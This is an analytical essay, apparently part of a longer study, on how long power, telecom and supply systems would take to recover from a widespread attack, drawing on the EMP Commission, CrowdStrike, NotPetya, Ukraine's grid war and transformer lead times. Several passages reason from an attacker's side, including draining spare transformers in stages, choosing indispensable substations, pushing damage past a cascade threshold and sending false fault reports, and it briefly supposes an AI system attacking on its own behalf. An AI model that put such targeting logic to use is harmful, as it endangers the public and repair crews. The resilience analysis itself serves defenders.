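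Suppose a country has ten regions with 1,000 crews each, and one region suffers 100,000 crew-days of damage. Its own crews would need 100 days to repair it. If each of the other nine regions sends half its crews, 5,500 crews are at work and the repairs take about 18 days. If all ten regions suffer the same damage, none has crews to spare and each needs 100 days. If *k* regions suffer this damage and the rest send half their crews, the repairs take 200*k*/(10 + *k*) days.

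| Regions damaged | Crews at work on the damage | Days to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,500 | 18 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 33 |
| 3 | 6,500 | 46 |
| 5 | 7,500 | 67 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 |

Striking a second region adds 15 days and a tenth adds only five, so an attacker can deprive defenders of much of the benefit of mutual aid without hitting the whole country.

However, the total damage in the table grows with the number of regions. If an attacker can do only 100,000 crew-days of damage in total and spreads it evenly over all ten regions, each has ten days of work. Recovery is then faster than the 18 days it takes when all the damage is in one region, because every crew in the country is working and none has to travel. Striking more regions slows recovery only if the attacker can do more damage in total.

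Fear of further strikes can also slow repairs, even if the attacker hits only one region. If the nine undamaged regions think they may be next and each sends only a tenth of its crews, the damaged region has 1,900 crews and needs 53 days. In a hurricane, utilities can release crews once the forecast shows that the storm will miss them, but they would have no such forecast for an attacker.

The EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) raises the same concern about mutual aid. Congress set up the commission to study electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth that can damage electronics over a huge area. Companies keep enough maintenance staff for routine work and bring in outsiders for anything larger, but after a pulse those outsiders would be busy with repairs in their own areas. Automation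 has also left few people who know how to run the equipment by hand. An intrusion into control systems would require specialists, who are scarcer than line workers. North American utilities have a mutual-aid programme for these specialists too, but a widespread intrusion would keep them busy at their own utilities.

### How power and telephones depend on each other

The EMP Commission describes a loop that starts when a telephone exchange loses its grid supply. Batteries take over, usually for a few hours, and then a generator if the site has one. When the generator's on-site fuel runs out, someone has to deliver more, which takes an open road, a depot with working pumps and a way to pay. The grid's operators use telecommunications to monitor their network and balance supply with demand. If the exchange stops working, they take longer to restore the power it needs.

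Such dependence is common at individual sites. DHS's *Sector Resilience Report Electric Power Delivery* (2014) reports that, of 41 substations the department had assessed, 59% relied on an outside source of electricity for their own operations, 62% on communications and 77% on information technology. A substation that relies on communications may keep running when they fail, but it may then need a crew that could have been working elsewhere.

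The loop closes only if stored energy runs out before power returns. The EMP Commission says that emergency generators generally have less than 72 hours of fuel, and that fire and pollution rules were reducing the amount kept in buildings. Planners try to stay within that limit by first restoring power to a few important customers, including fuel depots, telephone sites, gas compressors and power stations waiting to restart, as well as hospitals and waterworks. Black-start plants keep their own fuel, and many utilities have private radio networks. In the 2025 Iberian blackout, power returned well before a 72-hour fuel tank would have run out, but many mobile-phone sites with only batteries had already failed.

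But a priority list has to be accurate. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, grid operators ordered power cuts to keep the grid from collapsing. Some of the cuts stopped gas wells, processing plants and compressors whose owners hadn't registered them as critical. Less gas then reached the power stations, which were already short of gas because equipment had frozen.

The Canadian company Rogers faced a smaller circular dependency in July 2022, when a configuration error cut off its telephone and internet services for more than 12 million users. Its engineers relied on the same network to reach the equipment and to talk to one another, and they took about 14 hours to find the cause. Even so, most service was back about a day after it failed. No equipment had been damaged, staff could travel, and competitors' phones still worked.

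Operators often discover such dependencies only when something fails. In 1991 an accidentally cut fibre-optic cable in the New York area blocked 60% of calls into and out of the city and disabled air traffic control from Washington to Boston. Many companies' recovery plans assumed that specialists would fly to the fault, but the government grounded all civilian aircraft after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *People and Processes*, a study by NSTAC, the committee that advises the US president on telecommunications, concluded that cooperation between the power and telephone industries matters most at the local and regional level, where emergency responders seldom had effective ways to share information. The committee also thought local emergency centres should be able to reach one another without the public telephone network.

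A brief failure in one sector can also do lasting damage in another. In July 1994, lightning interrupted the power at the Pembroke refinery in Wales for 0.4 seconds, and further dips followed. Pumps and coolers tripped repeatedly. A valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, liquid hydrocarbons built up behind it, and part of the plant exploded. The EMP Commission reports that about a tenth of Britain's refining capacity was out of service for four and a half months. A recovery time based only on the return of electricity would leave out those months.

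### Studies of a catastrophic outage

The EMP Commission is the best-known source for the claim that past blackouts are a poor guide to a wide attack. Power usually returned within a day to several days after past blackouts, which the commission credits to working protective systems and communications and to spare parts from neighbouring grids. A nuclear explosion 100 kilometres up would expose about 4 million square kilometres to its electromagnetic pulse. The commission thought that, in a bad case, 70% or more of the United States could lose power at once. It expected damage to critical components to leave parts of the grid out of service for months to a year or more.

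The commission's evidence was mixed. Every control system it tested failed when exposed to a simulated pulse, though the failures varied even between ports on the same device, and the simulator didn't fully reproduce a real pulse. No adequate model existed for predicting how device failures would affect a whole grid, so the commissioners relied on judgement and past accidents.

The commission sponsored some modelling of dependence between sectors. In one model of power and telecommunications, automatic restarts bring back some telephone service in the first half hour, engineers begin repairing equipment after four hours, and backup power runs out after a day. From then on, each network's recovery depends on the other's, and both take significantly longer to recover than when modelled separately. The commission warned that the model did not represent any real system. It also described a larger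 simulation, of an explosion off California, as unrealistic because it left out physical damage.

Critics mainly dispute the amount of damage. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded from its own tests and modelling that a pulse could black out several states but probably not the whole country, and would damage few large transformers. The institute expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts if utilities first protected their electronics against the initial burst. Defenders of the commission replied that the institute had assumed too weak a pulse. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2016), a review by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that agencies were acting on the risk but could assess it further and coordinate better.

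The dispute doesn't much affect the commission's point about mutual aid, which depends only on many regions needing repairs at once. But a pulse reaches every exposed device instantly, while an AI attacker would have to gain access to its targets. The commission's scenario is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for such an attack.

In *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018), the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives and officials who advise the president, defined a catastrophic outage as one that lasts weeks or months, affects tens of millions of people across several states and exceeds what mutual aid can handle. A cyber-physical attack might complicate such an outage further. After interviewing experts, the council concluded that a catastrophic outage would overwhelm existing plans and resources. It recommended that sectors plan together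 and that communities set up places where people could find essential services such as water, fuel and communications.

This is useful advice on preparing for a long outage, but weak evidence that an attack would cause one. The council defined the outage as one that lasts a long time and exhausts mutual aid, then asked whether the country could cope.

### Cascades between coupled networks

Mathematicians have studied whether dependence between networks could turn moderate damage into total failure. The standard reference is *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010), inspired partly by a 2003 blackout in Italy.

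In its simplest model, each node in one network is paired with a node in another, and if either fails, so does its partner. An accident removes some of the first network's nodes at random, and their partners fail. In each network, only the largest connected cluster then keeps working. Nodes cut off from that cluster fail, and so do their partners, which may cut off more nodes, and so on until the failures stop.

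If *p* is the share of nodes that survive the accident and *k* is the average number of links per node, the share *P* still working at the end satisfies

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

when both networks are large and randomly connected. This has a solution other than zero only if *p* is at least about 2.46/*k*. With four links per node, the limit is 0.61. If the accident removes 38% of the nodes, about 37% are still working after the cascade. If it removes 39%, none are. A single network of the same kind would still have more than half its nodes working after losing 39%, and wouldn't disintegrate until it had lost 75%.

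If real infrastructure behaved the same way, an attacker who knew this limit could plan a strike that just exceeds it. But a part of a real grid that is cut off from the rest can keep running if it has its own generators, whereas the model counts those nodes as failed. The model also leaves out batteries at telephone exchanges and manual switching by grid operators, so it exaggerates how quickly failure spreads between sectors.

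In other ways the model is too optimistic. Electricity divides among all the available lines according to physical laws, so losing one line can overload another far away. A grid can therefore collapse while every node still has a path to every other. The model also leaves out repairs, so it estimates the damage left after a cascade but not how long recovery takes.

Kaul and Rumpf (2021), in *A Linear Input Dependence Model for Interdependent Networks*, distinguish models like this one, which consider only how nodes connect, from those that follow flows of electricity, water or traffic. Flow models can be all-or-nothing too. In one well-known version, a component stops completely if it receives any less than its full supply from another network. Kaul and Rumpf replace this rule with

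flow through the dependent component ≤ *α* × (flow delivered to it) + *β*.

If a pumping station needs 10 megawatts and gets 9, it pumps nothing under the old rule but can pump at 90% under the new one, with *β* at zero and *α* set to match its capacity. A positive *β* leaves the station some capacity even when no power is delivered, which could represent an on-site generator. Neither rule suits every component, because some equipment is all-or-nothing, such as a computer below its minimum voltage. But where partial supply gives partial service, a model with the old rule will predict too much failure.

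### Which network to repair first

When sectors depend on each other, the order of repairs also affects how long recovery takes. Suppose a power crew has 20 substations to fix, each of which takes one day if the local telephone hub works and two if it doesn't. If the telephone company repairs the hub in the first two days, the crew finishes on day 21. If the company doesn't know how much the hub matters and doesn't finish repairing it until day 10, the crew finishes on day 25. If the hub can't be repaired until the substations are back, the crew finishes on day 40.

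Huang, Chen and Zhu (2018), in *Distributed and Optimal Resilient Planning of Large-Scale Interdependent Critical Infrastructures*, model this kind of problem with a power grid and a subway. A power failure stops the trains, so repair workers take longer to reach the damaged grid. The paper calls this a "ping-pong effect". In the model, each site either works or doesn't, so a network of *n* sites has 2^*n* possible states. Finding the best repair plan for every state is impractical even with 15 sites.

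They then simplify the problem and show that, under certain assumptions, each site's owner can decide separately and still do as well as a central planner using the same approximation. Each owner needs to know the condition of the sites that affect its own, but not of every site in the country. This fits NSTAC's emphasis on local cooperation.

The assumptions are demanding, though. A repair at one site must not directly change another site's chance of working in the next step, and its cost must not depend on repairs at other sites. The second condition fails when sites compete for the same few crews, as they would after an attack that had used up mutual aid. Some of Huang and colleagues' further results also assume that repairs always succeed, but an attacker may be able to make them fail.

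*Interdependent network restoration* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2015) used realistic damage scenarios to compare central planning with separate decisions by each infrastructure's owner. Separate decisions made restoration less effective, but owners could avoid much of the loss by sharing their repair plans. Companies can do this without giving up control of their crews, though they may be less willing to share if they suspect that an intruder is reading the plans.

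Practice has lagged behind these models. *Toward Human-Centered Simulation Modeling for Critical Infrastructure Disaster Recovery Planning* (Ganji and Miles, 2018) examined earthquake planning for the San Francisco area, Washington State and Oregon. Experts grouped by sector estimated their own services' recovery times through discussion and judgement instead of computer models. The EMP Commission had found that each sector's recovery plans typically assumed only limited trouble in the others. If several sectors plan that way, their estimates may all be too short for a disaster that affects them together. Better software may not be ready to replace these expert estimates soon. *The State-of-the-Art Survey on Optimization Methods for Cyber-physical Networks* (Aslani, Mohebbi and Oughton, 2022) reviewed 108 papers on optimising networks that combine physical and computer systems, and called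 for methods that can handle larger networks.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Failures across many sectors can also end quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The computers crashed, and most crashed again when they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and some emergency call centres lost systems within hours of one another.

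CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the machines that had already received it. On many of them, someone had to start Windows in a recovery mode and delete a file. Encrypted disks also required a 48-digit recovery key, and some administrators' keys were on servers that had crashed too.

CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July, and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages may slightly overstate the recovery, because they include computers that never crashed. Some organisations needed more time after their computers were running again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system couldn't catch up with the backlog, while most other US airlines recovered sooner.

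At 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, or about 265,000 eight-hour working days. That work was spread over thousands of organisations with their own IT staff, so they didn't need to borrow many people from one another. As in the example of the ten regions, many repairers could work at once because the damage was widespread but limited in each place.

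The equipment was intact, and everyone soon knew the cause and that it had stopped. Staff could apply the same fix to every machine and trust the machines afterwards. The power also stayed on, so hardly anyone was trying to repair computers in a blackout. An attacker using the same update channel might have wiped disks or left hidden access behind. If checking and rebuilding a machine took four hours instead of 15 minutes, the same staff working at the same rate would have needed about 96 days to finish the work they did in the first six days. Companies can rebuild many machines automatically, which would shorten this, but they would first have to confirm that the rebuilding system was clean.

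### Can one attack work at many sites?

Power stations, refineries and water plants differ in age, layout and equipment. An attacker who learns how to damage one may have to start again at the next, and an instruction that opens a breaker at one substation may do nothing at another. This is a serious objection to scenarios in which infrastructure fails everywhere at once, especially if the attacker has to break machinery. Even if AI could prepare many different intrusions at the same time, it would still need access to each site and detailed knowledge of it.

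The usual reply is that different sites share software, suppliers and service companies, so one failure can affect many of them at once. CrowdStrike's customers had little in common apart from Windows and the security product. In February 2022, shortly before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, an attack on the satellite company Viasat also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany that communicated through its network.

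The turbines kept generating, though, and the CrowdStrike failure didn't destroy the computers. Shared software can let an attacker disable many sites at once without being able to destroy the machines there, which differ from site to site. The reply therefore supports the possibility of wide disruption more strongly than that of wide physical destruction. Disruption can still be expensive if engineers have to visit every site, but they can finish far sooner than if they had to wait for new equipment.

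Recovery is also faster when only some sites use the same product. Suppose 30% of the sites in the ten-region example use a flawed product, and the attack damages only those sites. If they are spread evenly, each region has 30,000 crew-days of work and finishes in 30 days without help. If they are all in three regions, repairs take 46 days, even with half of the other regions' crews helping. Both times are much shorter than the 100 days recovery would take if every site used the product.

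## Attacks on repair crews, transport and spare equipment

The repair times estimated so far hold only if crews have spare parts and can reach the damage safely. An attacker may find it easier to prolong an outage by using up spares, delaying transport or endangering crews than by destroying more of the network. Russia has done all three in Ukraine with missiles and drones. An attacker working only through computers could do some of the same things, though probably for shorter periods.

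### The slowest part to replace

When a substation loses several kinds of equipment, crews can usually replace them at the same time, so the site returns to full capacity when the slowest item is in place. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports that average US waits in the second quarter of 2025 were 128 weeks for power transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear (the breakers and switches that control the flow of current). A utility that lost both and had no spares would need about two and a half years, even if the switchgear arrived in half the time. With a spare transformer, it would wait 44 weeks for the switchgear.

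The slowest part determines full recovery rather than restoration time, because operators can often route electricity around a damaged site.

Large power transformers are usually the slowest equipment to replace. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a presentation for the US Department of Energy, gives several reasons. Makers build an average of only about 1.3 units of each design, so a transformer made for one substation often won't suit another. The largest weigh about 400 tons and need special railway wagons or trailers, as well as routes with bridges strong enough to carry them. Few American factories make them. Those factories also need a special steel that only one American company produces, and the rest is imported, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*.

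### Current lead times

American buyers waited only months for a transformer as recently as 2020. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, put the wait at two to four years and reported that one American factory was quoting five. Data centres, new power stations and the replacement of old equipment had all raised demand. Manufacturers had been through booms and busts and were wary of expanding.

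Waits for large transformers were still long in 2026. In January, the head of Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, cited waits of up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). In May, Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026) reported queues of up to four years for some high-capacity units. The most recent figure comes from a survey of 27 European transmission operators that ENTSO-E published in November. It found that waits for large transformers at 245 to 420 kilovolts generally exceeded 36 months, according to Chen Li's *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction*.

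Other estimates are lower. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lead times of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. The estimates differ partly because they cover different transformer sizes and countries. Power Peak Digest reported in June that, according to Rystad, lead times had largely stopped growing over the previous year and new factories due between 2026 and 2028 could shorten the longest ones.

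Relief may be slow, though. Daemers (2026) writes in *Europe's Power Grid Challenge* that the major manufacturers have full order books until the end of the decade and need three to four years to build new capacity. An engineering consultant told Reuters that the expansions under way probably wouldn't close the American supply gap within five years, because demand was still rising.

### When the spares run out

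A stock of spares hides these lead times until it is empty. Suppose a group of utilities has 20 usable spares and can install each within 4 weeks. Any further replacement takes 160 weeks from order to service, about the wait in the European survey. If an attack destroys *N* transformers and *N* is more than 20, the mean wait in weeks is

(20 × 4 + (*N* − 20) × 160) / *N*.

| Transformers destroyed | Replaced from stock | Ordered from a factory | Mean wait |
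|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 weeks |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 4 weeks |
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 35 weeks |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 56 weeks |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 108 weeks |

Losing 60 transformers is six times the damage of losing 10, but the mean wait for a replacement is 27 times as long. Utilities that had never lost more than 20 at once would have replaced every one in four weeks, and they could not use that record to predict the waits in the other rows.

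An attacker can also use up the stock of spares in stages. Suppose one attack destroys 15 transformers and another destroys 15 more a year later. Crews replace the first 15 from stock within 4 weeks, and the utilities immediately order 15 new spares. When the second attack comes in week 52, only five of the old spares are left, so the other ten sites wait until the order arrives in week 160. The mean wait after the second attack is then (5 × 4 + 10 × 108) / 15, or about 73 weeks, compared with 4 weeks after the first.

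These waits are how long utilities would go without equipment, not how long customers would go without electricity. Utilities would install the first spares where they would restore the most supply, so the last sites to get a transformer would tend to be those the grid could best do without. An attacker who knew the grid well would try to choose targets so that few of the damaged sites were ones the grid could do without.

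### How much of the wait is a queue?

Some people in the transformer trade think buyers cause much of the shortage. Patrick Tarver, who brokers transformers for several makers, told POWER, "There is not a shortage." He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the initial drawings. He thinks utilities' lists of approved suppliers and layers of internal rules keep faster offers from reaching anyone who could accept them.

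Tarver earns a margin of 12% to 15% on what he sells, so he has a reason to promote suppliers that utilities overlook, and POWER found his claim hard to verify. Other sources support parts of it, though. *Strengthening Europe's grid supply chains*, by the EU DSO Entity, which represents Europe's distribution operators, lists heavy paperwork and inflexible purchasing procedures alongside limited factory capacity. Reuters reports that some developers buy production slots well in advance, sometimes without a project to use them. Schwartz's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that buyers who shared their plans with manufacturers years ahead coped better with the long waits.

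This is encouraging for recovery from an attack, because governments can reorder a queue in an emergency. The head of Ukraine's grid operator said in the Kyiv Independent's *Destroy. Fix. Repeat* (November 2025) that even 750-kilovolt equipment takes no more than about a year to produce. If priority orders took 60 weeks instead of 160, the mean wait after losing 60 transformers would fall from 108 weeks to 41. Data centres and wind farms further down the queue would wait longer.

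However, giving some orders priority can't raise the factories' total output. If an attack destroyed transformers in several countries, each would want the next free production slot, and the countries with factories might supply themselves first.

An emergency doesn't automatically speed up purchasing either. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research centre, described a wartime case in which donors allocated money in March 2026. Seven or eight months later, buyers still hadn't signed contracts for every item, according to the news site Telegraf. Production takes another six to eight months, so contracting took up about half of the total wait.

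### Ukraine's search for parts

The energy company DTEK set up an office to find replacement equipment soon after the 2022 invasion. The office's head, Oleksiy Povolotskiy, told the Kyiv Independent that his team began by guessing the email addresses of European counterparts it had never needed to contact. The team gradually built a long list of suppliers, but by late 2025 they had little left to offer. Povolotskiy compared the work to "mopping the floor while the tap is still running" and warned that compatible equipment could run out within a year.

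Much of the equipment other countries could offer didn't fit Ukraine's grid. Ukraine transmits electricity mainly at 330 and 750 kilovolts, and few other countries use 750. DTEK had to refuse two decommissioned Swiss transformers worth $10 million each, and its search parties found nothing suitable in German power plants. Ukrenergo, the grid operator, had used up nearly all the second-hand equipment that suited its grid. Some European governments had also become less willing to part with equipment because they feared attacks on their own grids.

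New equipment was slow to arrive. Zaichenko, Ukrenergo's head, said lower-voltage items took up to three months to produce. In a Switchgear Magazine article, the head of DTEK's Odesa network said a transformer from abroad took about a year, compared with six to eight months in peacetime. Many of the Ukrainian factories that once made transformers had been destroyed or were under occupation.

By January 2026, Ukrainian energy companies had no power transformers left in stock, according to the Ukrainian non-paper (an unofficial diplomatic briefing) *Ukraine: Immediate Energy Restoration and Repair Needs* (2026). The energy ministry had begun to plan a national reserve of 38 transformers, 35 rated at 110 or 150 kilovolts on the high-voltage side and three at 35 kilovolts. The same document says that the average distribution company near the front needs about three 110- or 150-kilovolt transformers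 a month, and it lists nine regions at high risk. If each region has one such company, together they need 27 a month, and the 35 in the reserve would last less than six weeks. The reserve would include no transformers for the 330- and 750-kilovolt grid.

A government asking for aid has a reason to overstate its needs, so the reserve might last longer. Even at half that rate of use, it would run out in under three months, while replacements took most of a year. Such a reserve could shorten the outages after one large attack but could not keep up with this campaign.

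Ukraine did replenish its stocks during 2026. In November, Kharchenko said crews were drawing on reserves bought in advance, which might run out in February or March 2027. He expected deliveries due that autumn to arrive too late even for the following spring. Povolotskiy had made a similar forecast a year earlier, and the grid was still running when Kharchenko made his. Donors, purchases and improvised repairs have more than once delayed the point at which parts run out.

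Russia has also changed its targets within substations. Ukrenergo board member Ivan Yuryk told an industry meeting in November 2026 that only a direct hit from a ballistic or other heavy missile can break the protection Ukraine has built around its transformers. He said Russian forces know this and strike the rest of the substation instead, to cause many smaller faults and prolong repairs, Fakty ICTV reported. A high-voltage substation covers 12 to 25 hectares and contains many relays, switches and supports that can't be encased in concrete.

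Russia adapted, but the protection still helped. It shifted Russia's attacks from parts that take a year or more to replace towards parts that crews can often replace sooner, and Russia then needed many more hits for the same effect. In the week to 2 November, Russia attacked energy, oil and gas sites 94 times and caused 208 recorded cases of damage, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine's energy sector 94 times in week*.

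### Crews under attack

Russian strikes had killed at least 317 civilian employees of energy companies by 11 September 2026, or about six a month since the invasion, according to energy ministry figures in ZMINA's *Russian strikes kill 317 civilian energy workers over four years of war* (2026). The total isn't limited to repair crews, and more have died since. In November a drone hit a DTEK crew doing repairs near the front and killed Mykola Bogatyryov, a 50-year-old engineer (UA.News, *Russians killed a power utility worker with a drone*). At least 1,813 other energy workers have died while serving in the armed forces.

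The threat of another strike delays more repairs than actual strikes do. Ukrenergo's crews have to wait for the emergency service to let them into a damaged substation. They leave at each air-raid warning, and Kharchenko says follow-up drones delay the work for hours at a time. He estimated in November that about a week of undisturbed repairs would cut Kyiv's outages to four hours at most, and perhaps end them. By his account, lack of access was then delaying the city's recovery more than lack of parts.

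In the earlier backlog example, where crews make five repairs a day and the attacker causes four new losses, warnings that took up a tenth of the crews' working time would double the clearing time to 200 days.

Ukraine has used both air defence and extra pay to try to keep its repair crews working. In November the government backed an extra 30,000 hryvnias a month, from November to March, for people repairing critical infrastructure. Ukrenergo relies mainly on its own repair staff, which Yuryk called one of its greatest strengths. When it needs outside contractors, it sometimes loses them to other public bodies with bigger budgets.

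The railways that carry fuel and heavy equipment are targets too. According to the January non-paper, attacks had damaged more than 100 of the substations that power electric trains, several of them repeatedly. The railway needed about 120 replacement transformers at once, many of them custom-built for railway voltages, and strikes came faster than factories could make and deliver them. *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026) reports that the railway's new locomotives will not arrive before 2027.

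### Disrupting repairs without weapons

An attacker without missiles or drones could still interfere with the computers that companies use to order parts, book transport, send out crews and pay suppliers, though it can't empty a warehouse of transformers or force a crew to take shelter.

Past cyberattacks on freight companies have usually caused delays of days or weeks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled much of the computer network of the shipping line Maersk. Its chairman later said staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and had limited the fall in volume to about 20% by working manually. The same malware hit the parcel company TNT Express. Almost three weeks later its owner, FedEx, said customers still faced widespread delays and staff were doing much of the work by hand. In November 2023 the port operator DP World disconnected its Australian terminals from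 the internet after finding an intruder. Lorries could not collect or deliver there for about three days, and the company took another week to clear a backlog of about 30,000 containers.

Attacks on logistics add the most time, in proportion, to short repairs, which make up most of the historical record. Two weeks of disrupted freight adds about 1% to a 160-week wait for a transformer and 50% to a four-week installation of a spare. A 12-hour repair that needed a part from a distant depot would take more than two weeks.

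Large and small orders are also vulnerable in different ways. Moving a 400-ton transformer takes months of planning by a few specialists who know one another and can finish the job by telephone if the booking system fails. Poles, fuses, cable and diesel move in thousands of routine orders, which people would struggle to process by hand if the ordering systems failed. But utilities can keep weeks' worth of these cheaper items in their own yards, and a supplier that knows a utility well may deliver first and bill later.

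An attacker could also mislead the crews. False fault reports would waste their time just as air-raid warnings do, and if one call-out in ten were false, the backlog in the example would again take 200 days to clear. The attackers who hit Ukrainian power companies in December 2015 flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report outages, but crews still restored power within about six hours by working switches by hand. Crews also have a defence against false information about whether a line is live, because they normally test and earth it before touching it. But if they stop trusting the control room altogether, they have to drive out to check things an operator would otherwise confirm in seconds.

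Computer intrusions may do more harm when the attacker also has weapons. In May 2025, US and allied agencies warned that Russian military intelligence had hacked transport and logistics companies delivering aid to Ukraine and had sought information such as train schedules and cargo lists. An attacker with missiles could use such information to find and destroy a spare transformer, while a purely digital attacker could only delay its delivery.

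### Sharing, standardising and storing spares

Utilities can pool their spare transformers. Suppose ten utilities have two spares each, and one of them loses ten transformers. Its mean wait would be about 129 weeks with only its own spares, but 4 weeks with access to all 20. If all ten utilities lost six transformers each, the mean wait would be 108 weeks with or without pooling. Pooling spares, like mutual aid, works best when the damage is concentrated in a few places.

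Schemes for sharing spare equipment also have conditions. Since 2006, American utilities have run the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, whose members must sell spares to one another when terrorists destroy a substation and the president declares an emergency. An attack of unknown origin, or one by an AI system acting on its own behalf, might not clearly qualify. Other arrangements, such as Grid Assurance, a company that stores equipment for its member utilities, are broader.

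Standard designs would make each spare fit more sites. In the example, if only half of the 20 spares fitted the damaged substations, the mean wait after losing 20 transformers would be 82 weeks instead of 4. NIAC recommended standardisation and a "virtual reserve" in which the US government would be the buyer of last resort. In December 2024 the Department of Energy chose nine projects on flexible and other new transformer designs for more than $20 million in funding. But existing transformers will stay in service for decades, so a standard adopted now would take a long time to reach most of the grid.

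Mobile equipment can save time where it fits. In a 2012 trial, the Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three specially designed high-voltage transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them running within a week, but this was a single planned installation at a prepared site. According to the non-paper, Ukraine's distribution companies near the front each need two or three of the larger mobile substations every month, so mobile equipment also runs out under repeated attack.

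Refurbishing old transformers avoids much of the wait for a factory to build new ones, and Reuters reports that some American developers already do this while their new units are on order. Refurbishing requires repairable old units, and Ukraine had nearly run out of them at the voltages its grid uses. Refurbished units may also not last as long as new ones.

Povolotskiy preferred to stock a warehouse outside Ukraine with new transformers and other equipment, which he thought could arrive one or two weeks after an attack. Russian missiles would be unlikely to hit the warehouse, but a cyberattacker could disrupt its computers from anywhere, so its managers would need to be able to find and ship equipment without those computers. They would also need to check all equipment for tampering before accepting it.

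Money was the main obstacle for Ukraine, where some distribution companies were 30% short of their planned budgets. A richer country could afford more spares. At $10 million each, the price of the Swiss transformers, 40 extra spares would cost about $400 million. If they fitted, they would cut the wait after losing 60 transformers from 108 weeks to 4. But factories would need about three years to deliver them, and each spare would take a production slot from a transformer that someone already needed.

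## Corrupted backups, firmware and replacement parts

Spare parts and replacement software shorten an outage only if engineers trust them enough to install them. After an intrusion, the attacker may have altered them as well as the system that needs repair, so operators have to check them before they rebuild.

### What engineers rebuild from

To restore a control system, engineers reload settings and data from a backup, download software from suppliers and fit new parts where the old ones no longer work. They also rely on firmware, the software built into a device, which a factory reset usually leaves in place. If an attacker has changed any of these, the repair can put the attacker's code back into the system.

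Much of the grid, including poles, cables and the steel cores of transformers, contains no code, so crews can put these parts into service after a cyberattack exactly as they would after a storm. Only the relays, controllers, computers and networks might be corrupted, but operators need them to run the rest of the grid remotely.

### Contain, eradicate, recover

Gruetzemacher's scheme closely follows the order of response in a long-standing guide to computer intrusions from NIST, the US standards agency. Responders contain the intrusion, eradicate it, and only then recover by returning systems to service.

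If defenders don't remove the attacker completely, whatever they missed comes back with the restored system. Suppose a rebuild takes 10 days and has a 60% chance of removing the attacker completely. If each failure means starting over, the expected outage is 10/0.6, or about 17 days. If three extra days of checking per rebuild raised that chance to 95%, the expected outage would fall to 13/0.95, or about 14 days. If the same improvement took eight extra days, the expected outage would be about 19 days, longer than with no extra checking. Operators have to decide how long to spend checking without knowing the real probabilities, because they don't know what they have missed.

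Defenders can avoid much of the search for hidden changes by wiping a machine and reinstalling everything, but they need a clean copy to install from.

### Checking 200 devices

If a utility has 200 devices, each with an independent 99% chance of being clean, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.99^200, or 13%. If each device has a 99.9% chance, the chance that all are clean is 82%.

Getting from 99% to 99.9% requires a check that catches nine out of ten compromised devices. If a specialist needed four hours to check each device, 200 devices would take 800 hours, or ten working days for a team of ten. Four hours may be too low, because engineers can't rely on what a device reports about itself. Altered firmware can falsify those reports, so engineers may have to take the device out of service, read its memory directly and compare the contents with a copy from the manufacturer, and that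 copy also has to be clean.

If the devices' states are not independent, the chance that all 200 are clean can be higher or lower than the calculation assuming independence gives. If all 200 got their firmware from one file, they are either all clean or all compromised, so the chance that all are clean rises to 99%, with a 1% chance of a common-mode failure of every device at once. But an intruder who wants a way back in needs only one or two hiding places. If the intruder always leaves exactly two of the 200 devices compromised, a device picked at random still has a 99% chance of being clean, but the chance that all 200 are clean is zero.

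Better checks narrow this range. If each device has a 99.9% chance of being clean, the chance that all 200 are clean is at least 80%, regardless of any correlation between devices.

### NotPetya and Maersk's one surviving copy

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through an automatic update to a program that companies used to file tax returns in Ukraine. Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, described the damage to the company in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019). It infected 55,000 of Maersk's PCs and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. It destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 1,000 of 1,200 applications. Banks's server counts differ between talks, but the scale of the damage is not in doubt.

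The most serious loss was Active Directory, the central record of users, machines and their permissions. *Detecting and Mitigating AD Compromises*, a government guide, warns that whoever controls this directory gains privileged access to every system it manages. A company rebuilding its network therefore needs a copy it can trust. Maersk found one in Lagos, where a 48-hour power cut had taken a server offline before the malware could reach it, and a company jet collected the hard drive. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), Banks estimated that this copy saved as much as four weeks.

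Maersk had other backups because the malware had not infected its mainframes, Linux machines or main storage network, but the index to those backups was on an infected server. Microsoft could break the malware's encryption, but only one machine at a time, so Banks chose to rebuild the machines. He thought this saved another eight to ten days. Staff planned to send the clean software to offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them. Maersk instead sent it over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte, which would have been impossible if the attack had disabled those networks too.

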